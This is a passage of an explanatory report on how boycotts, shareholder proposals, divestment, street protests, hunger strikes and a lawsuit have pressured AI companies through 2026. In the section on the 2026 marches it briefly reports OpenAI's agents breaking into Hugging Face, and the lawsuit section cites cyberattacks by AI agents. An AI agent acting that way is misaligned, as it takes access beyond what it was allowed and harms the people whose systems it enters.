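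OpenAI says it has protections beyond the contract's wording: the Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety software that screens their use, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved. Tillipman accepts that these controls may be the most useful protection in the deal, since ending a contract after a violation comes too late for the people under surveillance. But she asks which provision would take precedence if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", which suggests that OpenAI would be reluctant to insist on the block.

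The critics have shown that a determined government lawyer could find loopholes in the amendment. That doesn't make it worthless, because even with loopholes it makes the most obvious abuses a breach of contract, which the earlier text did not clearly do. Outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped the Pentagon from doing anything, because the work is classified and they can't see the rest of the contract.

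### Why some companies moved in days

In the three quick cases, the public could see the problem directly. ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o was gone, strangers could see Grok's pictures under people's posts, and lawyers could examine OpenAI's contract language for flaws as soon as the company published it. But Character.AI's conversations were private, and the public learned of the worst ones mainly when grieving parents sued.

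The quick changes were also easy to make. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers and only had to put it back on a menu. xAI could restrict a feature to subscribers within days, though getting its software to refuse reliably was much harder. OpenAI needed the Pentagon's agreement to amend the contract, but it did not have to build anything. Character.AI, by contrast, had to take its central feature away from teenagers and develop a replacement. Earlier campaigns' demands, such as longer safety testing before each launch, would have added work to every future model.

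Refusing would also have had immediate consequences. ChatGPT subscribers pay by the month and can switch to a competitor in minutes. British law allows Ofcom to fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and to ask a court to block its service. The lawsuits against Character.AI could have led to large damages, but only after years of litigation, so the company had less reason to act quickly.

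Regulators mattered more than customers in the Grok case. Many of the people harmed were not xAI's customers, and the first limit still let paying customers make the images. The second followed national law, with X promising to block some images only where they were illegal. Pressure on Character.AI also came from courts and lawmakers, and its young customers lost something they wanted.

The Pentagon amendment is harder to attribute to a single cause. No regulator or court demanded it, and Tillipman credits both the boycott and the employees' letter. OpenAI changed the contract before it could have known how many subscribers would leave for good, so the prospect of lasting damage to its reputation probably mattered more than lost revenue, much as King found with older boycotts. Google's staff, who had no comparable customer revolt behind them, failed to stop a similar contract eight weeks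 later. This suggests, though it can't prove, that OpenAI's staff needed the customer backlash to succeed.

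## Shareholder proposals and divestment

Shareholders who dislike what an AI company does can ask its other shareholders to vote for a change, or they can divest, which means selling their shares and urging others to do the same. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, and their shareholders voted on a series of proposals about AI between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were private for most of that time, so their investors had to use other means.

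### How a shareholder proposal works

Every listed American company holds an annual meeting, where shareholders elect directors and vote on other business. Few shareholders attend, and most vote in advance on a form the company sends with a proxy statement, a booklet that explains each item.

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets a shareholder put a proposal in the company's proxy statement at the company's expense. She needs $2,000 of shares if she has held them for three years, or $25,000 if she has held them for one. The company usually prints a reply urging shareholders to vote no. As the National Law Review explains, most proposals are advisory, so managers can legally ignore one that wins a majority.

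The rule also affects what shareholders ask for. A company may exclude a proposal that deals with its ordinary business or tries to micromanage the company. If a charity proposed that Google give safety testers three more weeks with each model, Google would have a good argument for excluding it. A request for a report on AI risks is much more likely to reach the ballot, so most proposals ask for one.

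A shareholder proposal can influence a company without passing. The company may offer a concession before the meeting if the proposal's backers withdraw it, because a public vote takes up managers' time and draws attention to the complaint. If the vote goes ahead and 30 percent of shareholders support the proposal, the directors learn that some large investors are unhappy, and those investors also vote on whether the directors keep their seats. The same proposal can return the next year if it won at least 5 percent of the vote the first time, 15 percent the second time or 25 percent any later time.

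### Falling support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, tracked AI proposals at three of the largest technology companies. Its *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support for the proposals fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The number of proposals reached double figures for the first time in 2026.

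Investors probably lost less interest in AI risks than the fall in average support in 2026 suggests, because much of the fall came from less popular proposals. One of these, for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon, got 0.001 percent. Proposals that came back in 2026 did about as well as before. A request that Alphabet report on its use of outside data to train AI got 12.3 percent in 2025 and 12.2 percent in 2026. Support for the same request at Meta went from 9.9 to 10.2 percent. At Amazon, support for a report on whether data centres would stop the company meeting its climate targets slipped from 20.1 to 18.4 percent.

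The drop in support after 2024 is larger and harder to dismiss. In 2024 the campaign group Open MIC and its partners asked Meta and Alphabet to report annually on the risk of generative AI spreading false information, on their plans to reduce the harm, and on how they would measure whether those plans worked. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) put support among investors other than founders and insiders at 56.3 percent at Meta and 45.7 percent at Alphabet. When another investor asked Alphabet for a report on AI misinformation in 2026, support among outside shareholders was only about 29 percent. The proposals differed, as did the methods used to estimate support, but the differences in method were slight and can't account for the whole gap.

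One likely reason is that big fund managers have become less willing to support social and environmental proposals on any subject. Glass Lewis also thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. Consistent with that, a proposal to put AI oversight in the charter of Alphabet's audit committee got only 3.7 percent of the vote, though Glass Lewis suggests investors may also have worried that audit committees already had too much to do.

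Most of these proposals asked for a report, on subjects such as training data, misinformation, privacy, discrimination, water and electricity. Hardly any addressed whether a company should delay a dangerous model. In 2025, Alphabet defeated three proposals that asked only for reports on the risks its AI posed to free speech, public welfare and human rights (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech*, 2025).

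### What founders' votes do to the result

Alphabet's dual-class share structure gives its founders more votes per share than other investors. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and a third class carries none. Class B makes up 6.9 percent of the company's shares but 58.9 percent of its votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a financial-data company's analysis of results from Alphabet's official 8-K filing. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 percent of the votes, so no shareholder proposal can pass if they oppose it.

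The vote on AI data oversight shows how much this matters. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on the proposal, counting abstentions, and 1,511 million were in favour:

1,511 ÷ 12,370 = 12.2 percent

Alphabet doesn't publish results for each class of share, so outsiders have to guess how the Class B holders voted. Suppose they cast all 8,358 million of their votes against the proposal, as the board recommended. Taking those votes out leaves 4,012 million:

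1,511 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = about 38 percent

This figure is an upper limit, because support among everyone else was lower if any Class B holders stayed away or voted in favour. Removing only the votes of Page and Brin, about 7,474 million, gives 31 percent. Either way, support among ordinary shareholders was at least two and a half times the official figure, but most of them still voted no.

The table gives the 2026 results for several AI proposals. The last column excludes all Class B votes at Alphabet but only Mark Zuckerberg's votes at Meta, using figures from Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results*.

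| Proposal | Company | Official support | Estimate without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 38% |
| Report on data used to train AI | Meta | 10.2% | 33% |
| Report on AI misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 29% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 12% |
| Report on water use and AI | Alphabet | 1.5% | 5% |

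The AI proposals lost mainly because they had too few supporters, and none would have passed under equal voting. Founders' control did block a proposal to give every share the same vote, which would otherwise have passed easily. It officially got 31.1 percent at Alphabet and 26.5 percent at Meta, but an estimated 96 and 85 percent when founders' votes are excluded.

Founders' votes can also help to keep a proposal off later ballots, because the thresholds for resubmission use the official result. Alphabet's shareholders have voted on AI data oversight at least twice, so it needed 15 percent to be sure of returning in 2027. It missed that mark officially but would have cleared it easily without Class B. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists it as free to return, which appears to be a mistake.)

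### Alphabet's new committee

In October 2025 Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee on its board. When investors asked it the following year to put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter, Alphabet cited the new committee as a reason to vote against the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only case in which a proposal arguably influenced the company, with the change coming before the vote.

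The dates don't support that reading. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in a database run by an investor network, reproduces the proposal's text. In it, the investors object to changes Alphabet made to its committees' charters in October 2025, so they must have written it after those changes. Earlier AI proposals could have had some influence, but a lawsuit explains the committee better.

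Shareholders including two Michigan pension funds sued Alphabet's leaders on the company's behalf, accusing them of exposing it to antitrust penalties. To settle the case, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Alphabet could not vote down the lawsuit as it could a shareholder proposal.

The case was about competition law rather than dangerous AI, and the new committee may be of little use to people worried about AI. According to the proposal's text, Alphabet used the October 2025 changes to remove oversight of civil and human rights, a duty it had added in 2020, from the two committees' charters. The investors who filed the proposal considered the changes a step backwards, although a campaigner who counted new committees would record them as progress.

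### Microsoft's human rights vote

Microsoft has only one class of voting shares, so its shareholder votes are easier to interpret. At its annual meeting in December 2025, more than 26 percent of votes supported a proposal for a report on whether its human rights checks work. The filers wanted Microsoft to assess whether customers, including armed forces, were misusing its AI and cloud services.

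Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit more than two months before the vote, so the vote can't explain that decision. It might have encouraged the company to publish a summary of its investigation in June 2026, but Microsoft had already promised to share its findings. The filers were not satisfied. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that the summary does not explain how the investigators worked or whether the military used surveillance data to choose targets, and sets no deadlines for the improvements it lists.

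The investors filed the proposal again. A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, led the filing, and 55 other shareholders joined it. Together they held more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as the filers had the year before. That is still a tiny part of the company, but the increase suggests that larger investors had joined. Microsoft scheduled the new vote for 8 December 2026, and its board recommended rejecting this and three other shareholder proposals, as *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reported six days before the meeting.

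A better report on its human rights checks might have led Microsoft to find the misuse before journalists did, but only if the company had looked in places that its first review missed. Under the proposal, Microsoft would report on whether the checks are effective, so the proposal addresses means-ends decoupling. Most AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta would only have the companies describe the risks.

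### Whether investors get substance or disclosure

Research on older campaigns gives investors some reason for pessimism. In *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance* (2007), David, Bloom and Hillman studied shareholder proposals on social issues at American companies in the 1990s. Managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who were powerful and whose claims seemed legitimate and urgent. But companies that faced more proposals later got worse ratings for social conduct. David and colleagues suggest that managers spent money and effort resisting the pressure, and that many settlements were symbolic.

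Activists may have picked companies that were already getting worse, which would produce the same pattern. Ratings of social conduct are also crude. The study is therefore better evidence that settlements often fail to improve conduct than that activism makes it worse.

In *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks*, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) studied a narrower outcome and found a more encouraging result. Large American companies that faced environmental proposals went on to disclose more about their climate risks. The effect was stronger when the activists were institutions, such as pension funds, and stronger still when those institutions tended to hold shares for a long time.

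The two studies are compatible, because a company can respond to a request for disclosure by disclosing more while its conduct stays the same or gets worse. Investors can also compare companies' emissions in tons, but most AI reports have no such unit, so a company can fill a report on "the risks of AI misinformation" with descriptions of its policies. Investors who want more would have to ask for particular facts, such as how many days outside testers had with each model before launch. They would also have to get the request past the rule on ordinary business.

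### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal could ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, by Keel, May and colleagues, reports that the staff stopped giving their view in most cases in November 2025 and stopped entirely in August 2026.

Companies generally kept including shareholder proposals in their 2026 proxy statements, although many investors had expected them to stop. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) cites a count in which 66 percent of known proposals had made it into proxy statements by mid-June 2026, compared with 59 percent a year earlier. Amazon was an exception. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals, but SEC staff agreed on only five, and four of the twelve reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, with nobody at the SEC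 reviewing its reasons, and shareholders voted on none of them.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law (SEC 2026). State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether a company had to print a shareholder's proposal. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that an investor with no right to have her proposal printed could still raise it at the meeting, but would generally have to prepare and distribute her own voting materials. A large pension fund could afford that, but an order of nuns or a small charity would struggle to.

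The SEC also objects to the bargaining power the rule gives investors, who can submit a proposal, or threaten to, and then negotiate over its withdrawal. Campaigners regard this as the rule's main benefit. The SEC has a fair point that companies pay to handle proposals most shareholders reject, such as the AI proposals. But without the rule, investors with popular proposals would lose their bargaining power too, and at companies with dual-class shares, even a very popular proposal can look like a failure.

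*Filling The Void* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls the argument about legal authority "startling" because, if it is right, the rule has presumably been unlawful for much of its 85 years. Lawyers expect a court challenge. They also expect the SEC to adopt the plan, since all of its commissioners are Republican appointees, according to BCLP's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026). The public had until 20 November to comment. Some commenters warned that investors who lost the right to file proposals might file lawsuits instead, according to Corso's *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (2026). Alphabet's compliance settlement gives those investors a precedent.

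Microsoft promised to apply the existing ownership thresholds for shareholder proposals for one more year, whatever the SEC decided, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). It made the promise in a deal with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the AI data proposals at Alphabet and Meta. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) describes the deal as the settlement of a proposal the group had filed at Microsoft.

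This was a real concession, won without a vote. It has a date, and a shareholder can test it by submitting a proposal. But it required little of Microsoft, which only agreed to keep doing what it already did. The deal protects shareholders' right to ask for something but doesn't commit Microsoft to agree. Procter & Gamble told its shareholders to vote against a similar proposal, which it called premature.

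### What selling the shares does

Campaigners who give up on shareholder votes can try to raise a company's cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for funding it. If some investors refuse to hold its shares, the remaining ones have to hold more of them. That leaves them less diversified, so they want a higher return. The company's new projects must then earn more to be worth building, and it may drop the weakest ones.

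The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out how large this effect is likely to be in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. In simplified form, the rise in the cost of capital is roughly four numbers multiplied together:

- the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets
- the targeted companies' share of the whole market
- the share of money that boycotts them, divided by the share that doesn't
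- the part of their shares' movements that investors can't get by holding other shares

These round numbers are invented to show the method. Investors expect shares to return 6 percentage points more than safe assets, and the targeted companies make up 10 percent of the market. Investors with a tenth of all the money refuse to own the companies' shares, so the third number is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. Those shares have a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of the market, so the last number is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

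6 percent × 0.10 × 0.11 × 0.36 = about 0.024 percent

With the boycott, a company that had to earn 10 percent on a new data centre would have to earn 10.024 percent, or about $2.4 million more a year on a $10 billion project. If investors with half of all the money joined, the increase would be only about 0.2 percentage points. Using real market data, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that socially minded investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of all wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point. They concluded that such investors should keep their shares and use their votes.

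The result depends on other people being willing to buy the shares. That is a safe assumption for Alphabet, but less safe for a private developer that raises tens of billions of dollars from a few backers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI could not easily have replaced SoftBank within a week. Persuading one such investor to withdraw might have more effect than persuading thousands of people to sell Alphabet shares. No campaign is known to have done this to a leading AI developer.

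*Exit versus Voice*, by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, compares selling with voting more directly. (Hart, a Nobel laureate, backed the 2025 letter against OpenAI's conversion.) Suppose a change would cost a company $10 million in profit and save the public $50 million. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $10 if the change passed, so she needs to care only slightly about other people to vote for it. If she sells her shares instead, somebody less concerned can buy them, and the company has little reason to change. In the paper's model, voting leads to the better outcome for society whenever most shareholders are even slightly socially responsible and have spread their money widely.

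That argument depends on shareholder votes deciding the matter. The founders of Alphabet and Meta can outvote all other shareholders, and most American shareholder proposals are advisory. At Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder has that control, AI proposals have fallen well short of a majority. Large fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers, and they may judge a proposal by its effect on returns even if the savers would accept a small loss.

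### The South African precedent

Supporters of divestment most often cite the campaign against apartheid. From the 1970s, universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and many of those companies left the country. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that neither the pressure on companies nor their departures had much visible effect on the share prices of the firms involved or on South Africa's financial markets.

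This fits Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation, but it doesn't show that the campaign failed. Selling shares drew attention to apartheid and helped build support for the sanctions Congress imposed in 1986, and share prices would not necessarily reflect either effect. South Africa was much more vulnerable to lenders than to shareholders. In 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South Africa, other banks followed, and the government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The banks were worried about losing money as well as under political pressure, so campaigners can claim only some of the credit.

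Investors and students have demanded divestment from companies that make or sell AI, but the best-known examples concern war rather than dangerous models. In 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in Palantir because of the company's work for Israel. The same year, student protesters at Columbia University asked the university to sell its holdings in companies with ties to Israel, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it refused. All four companies kept their contracts.

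### Investors against OpenAI's board

The clearest case of investors changing an AI developer's decision involved no shareholder vote. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors in the for-profit company under the nonprofit had no say in the dismissal. OpenAI had warned them that it would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

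OpenAI's investors still had several ways to apply pressure. Microsoft had committed around $13 billion to the company and supplied the computers it ran on. Within three days of Altman's firing, it offered jobs to him, Greg Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and staff would lose the chance to sell at that price if the company collapsed. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board.

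More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman, and some probably acted for that reason alone. But Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, and the share sale gave employees a financial reason to want him back. He returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him stayed on the board.

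The evidence is mixed on whether investors defeated a board that wanted more safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to Altman's dismissal. Two of the departing directors argued that Altman's conduct had made it impossible to oversee the company properly. The board had been designed to put OpenAI's mission above investors' profits, but whatever its motives, it could not carry out its most important decision when investors and staff both opposed it.

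The shareholder proposals at Alphabet look weak compared with the pressure from OpenAI's investors. Alphabet's investors had a legal right to vote but got no visible change in how the company handled AI. OpenAI's investors helped reverse a decision in less than a week without having a vote, because they could offer or withhold things OpenAI needed immediately.

### What Anthropic's flotation gives investors

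Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Protesters demonstrated on the day, but the listing also gave critics some new tools. Anthropic must now publish audited accounts and regular reports on its business, including the main risks to it, and a scandal can move its share price.

Investors who lose money because a company misled them can sue. This gives Anthropic's statements to shareholders about safety a legal weight that its blog posts never had. If it told shareholders that it tested every model before release and a leak showed that it had skipped some, it could face claims for damages as well as bad publicity. American courts often dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously, so the protection depends on how specific the company was. It also covers only investors' losses, not harm to anyone else.

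Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if the directors of such a company neglect its public purpose. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a wealthy donor or a charitable foundation could buy enough to bring a case. Winning would be harder, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no personal stake in it.

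Control of the board is the main power that Anthropic's governance withholds from ordinary shareholders. The company designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, to choose a majority of the directors. As long as the Trust supports its directors, this design prevents investors who want faster growth from voting out a board that delays a product, which they could do at most companies.

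The Trust's power to appoint directors protects the board from the investors most likely to object to a costly delay, which someone worried about safety might welcome. But it also limits shareholders who want more caution. If the Trust appointed directors who neglected the company's mission, a coalition of pension funds and charities could not replace them through an ordinary vote and would have to rely on the trustees' judgement. However, when Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

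The Trust's legal powers also don't protect against the kind of pressure that OpenAI's board faced. Anthropic needs computers, capital and staff who expect their shares to be worth something. If its directors stopped a profitable model and the share price collapsed, employees could leave and cloud providers could press for a change of course, even without a vote.

Investors who bought in November can't use Rule 14a-8 until November 2027, because they have to hold $25,000 of voting shares for a year before they can file a proposal. The rule may no longer exist by then. Lawyers expect the SEC to finish much of its current rulemaking in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

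## Street protests, hunger strikes and a lawsuit to halt development

Shareholder proposals mostly asked AI companies for reports, while people who protest outside the companies' offices usually want them to stop building more powerful models. Since early 2025, protesters have marched, fasted, blocked doors and gone to court. No model release is known to have changed as a result, so the case for these protests has to rest on slower and less direct effects.

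### What the groups want

PauseAI, the group that protested over Gemini 2.5 Pro, wants an international pause on developing the most powerful AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that PauseAI forbids its members from doing anything illegal. Stop AI, a more confrontational group, began with two activists who met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, according to Morgan (2026) in *Inside the AI resistance*. Stop AI wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. When its members demanded in February 2025 that OpenAI close, police arrested three of them for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

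Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi, has a single demand, that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing work on the most advanced models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Financial Express, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* explains that people could keep using existing systems during the pause. Researchers would move from training larger models to narrower applications and safety work.

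Two newer campaigns joined them in 2026. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions launched Irreplaceable in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the campaign wants federal legislation and a freeze on AI development while Congress writes the rules. Ban RSI wants a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and train their own successors, according to UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*.

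### Why a conditional pledge costs less

Trazzi first made his conditional demand in September 2025. Thubron (2025) reports in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* that he wanted Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, to say he would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to" within a couple of weeks.

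The conditional pledge addresses Karnofsky's objection to Anthropic pausing alone, because a company that accepts it gives up nothing until every major rival has stopped, and by then has much less reason to fear falling behind. Under an outright halt, the company would lose its next model while its competitors carried on.

The condition also makes it unlikely that a company would ever have to act. If a laboratory had six major rivals, each with an 80 percent chance of credibly pausing, and they decided independently, the chance of all six pausing would be about 26 percent. With a 50 percent chance for each, it would be under 2 percent. But companies watch each other, so one public pledge might make the next more likely. Trazzi is counting on this, and told Business Insider that if enough leaders speak up, "you get global coordination around a pause".

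However, pledges alone might not start a pause. If seven companies each promise to stop once the other six have stopped, all seven can continue indefinitely without breaking their promises. An agreement that took effect on a fixed date after the seventh signature would solve this problem. The demand could be read either way, because "does the same" might mean pausing or only committing to pause.

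A conditional pledge is also harder to verify. If a company promises to launch nothing for a year, anyone can see whether it launches something, although it might still train models in secret. But a company that intends to keep a conditional pledge behaves the same as one that doesn't until the condition is met. If rivals began to stop, the company could still argue that one of them was hiding a training run, or that a small laboratory abroad was "major". Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* points out that training is hard to see from outside because it needs only a data centre with the right hardware.

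The pledge might still be worth having, because a chief executive who had publicly promised to join a worldwide pause would find it awkward to lobby against a treaty that created one.

### The 2025 hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes, and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and do everything he could to end the race. Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reports that Trazzi ended his strike within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, and that Sheremet planned to continue. Reichstadter ended his strike after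 30 days.

The hunger strikes got a good deal of press for a protest by three people. Morgan lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered the strikes, but says neither company responded. Trazzi said a colleague had passed his letter to Hassabis.

Hunger strikes put the most pressure on an opponent who is responsible for keeping the striker alive, such as a prison. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such duty to people protesting outside, so the strikers could only hope to embarrass them. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company and that protesters have to come every day and be "actually annoying". Persistence helps keep a story in the news, but a fast has a physical limit, and the company can wait for it to end.

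### The marches of 2026

Stop the AI Race organised its first large march on 21 March 2026, from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest yet in the United States, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. President Trump, by contrast, had just urged Congress to limit AI companies' liability, according to Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026). The next march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026).

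The September march ended at City Hall. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that the marchers asked the mayor to declare a local state of emergency over AI and called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit. They also wanted a global treaty limiting the capabilities of advanced AI. On 20 October, Irreplaceable organised walkouts in 50 American cities and on college campuses, aimed at Congress.

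Several protests took place around Anthropic's IPO. On 9 November, police in New York arrested five people for blocking an entrance to Anthropic's offices, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Those protesters were worried about a financial crash rather than dangerous models. Stop AI gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters on 17 November, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026).

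Two groups protested on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Speakers at the first rally included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that Coxon wanted Anthropic to lobby for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the building's doors. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and released them with citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

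Reports of the crowds in San Francisco often disagree.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Reported crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Stop the AI Race | Dozens (Republic World); nearly 200 (Futurism, and Trazzi himself) |
| 11 July | Stop the AI Race | Over 200 (Hindustan Times, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*); hundreds (Hunter); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race | Dozens (Africanews) |
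| 20 October | Irreplaceable | About two dozen outside OpenAI (KQED) |
| 19 November | Ban RSI, then Stop AI | About three dozen by 11 a.m. (UA.News, relaying the *Guardian*); around 100 (Digital Journal); more than 100 (International Business Times UK) |

The November figures may all be right, because the lowest is from an hour before Stop AI's sit-in. The July figures are harder to reconcile. Attendance did not grow steadily during the year, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and gave people a new reason to worry. This may be partly because the two best-attended marches were on Saturdays and the later protests were on working days.

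Even 400 people is a small crowd, a tenth of the number of Google employees who signed the Maven petition. But press coverage mattered more than crowd size in the older protests that researchers studied, so a small protest that makes the news might worry a company more than a large one that gets no coverage.

### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that several people skipped Thanksgiving dinner with him. On 2 December, the tenth day of his strike, Pho (2026) asked in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures.

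Callender said he would end his hunger strike if any one of eight conditions was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One was that Anthropic halt all AI research and training and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Another was that it put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. He would also stop if countries ratified a treaty halting AI development, or if California or the federal government used executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement. The other four conditions included his health falling below limits he had set and a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours.

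The warning label was a clever demand because it would delay no model, Anthropic could add it without waiting for its competitors, and anyone with the app could check whether it was there. Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity, but customers rarely read a prospectus, and a company trying to sell software to banks would dislike showing them the same warning in its app. Meeting any one condition would have ended the strike, so Anthropic had evidently not added the label by 2 December.

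Tom's Hardware reports that Callender thought "it would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for 40 days or more. He may be right, but Reichstadter had already fasted outside the same building for 30 days without getting a concession.

### What the companies said

The companies mostly ignored the protesters. Financial Express reported after the July march that the companies had not directly answered the marchers' demand, and Anthropic did not immediately reply when KALW asked about the protest before its IPO.

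Hassabis came closest to accepting the conditional pledge. When a Bloomberg journalist raised the idea of a collective pause in a January 2026 interview, he answered "I think so", according to Stop the AI Race's website. Trazzi had wanted him to say roughly that four months earlier. The hunger strike may have helped prompt the journalist's question, but Hassabis might have given the same answer if there had been no strike.

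Hassabis's remark was also much less than a commitment. He gave no date and did not say which companies would have to stop or who would check. His position restrained Google little because it depended on competitors pausing too. None had, so Google could release Gemini 3.1 Pro the following month without contradicting him.

Leaders of several AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, and OpenAI held back a model that month. The companies had just suffered serious security failures, which explain these decisions much better than marches by a few hundred people do.

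### The lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking the halt to development that protesters had failed to get from the companies. The nonprofits were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

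The nonprofits suing the AI companies are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Unlawful" covers breaches of most other laws, so plaintiffs can use this law to enforce those. The nonprofits appear to be relying on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community's health or interferes with its use of property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of computer systems. They point to cyberattacks by AI agents and to executives' own warnings of catastrophe.

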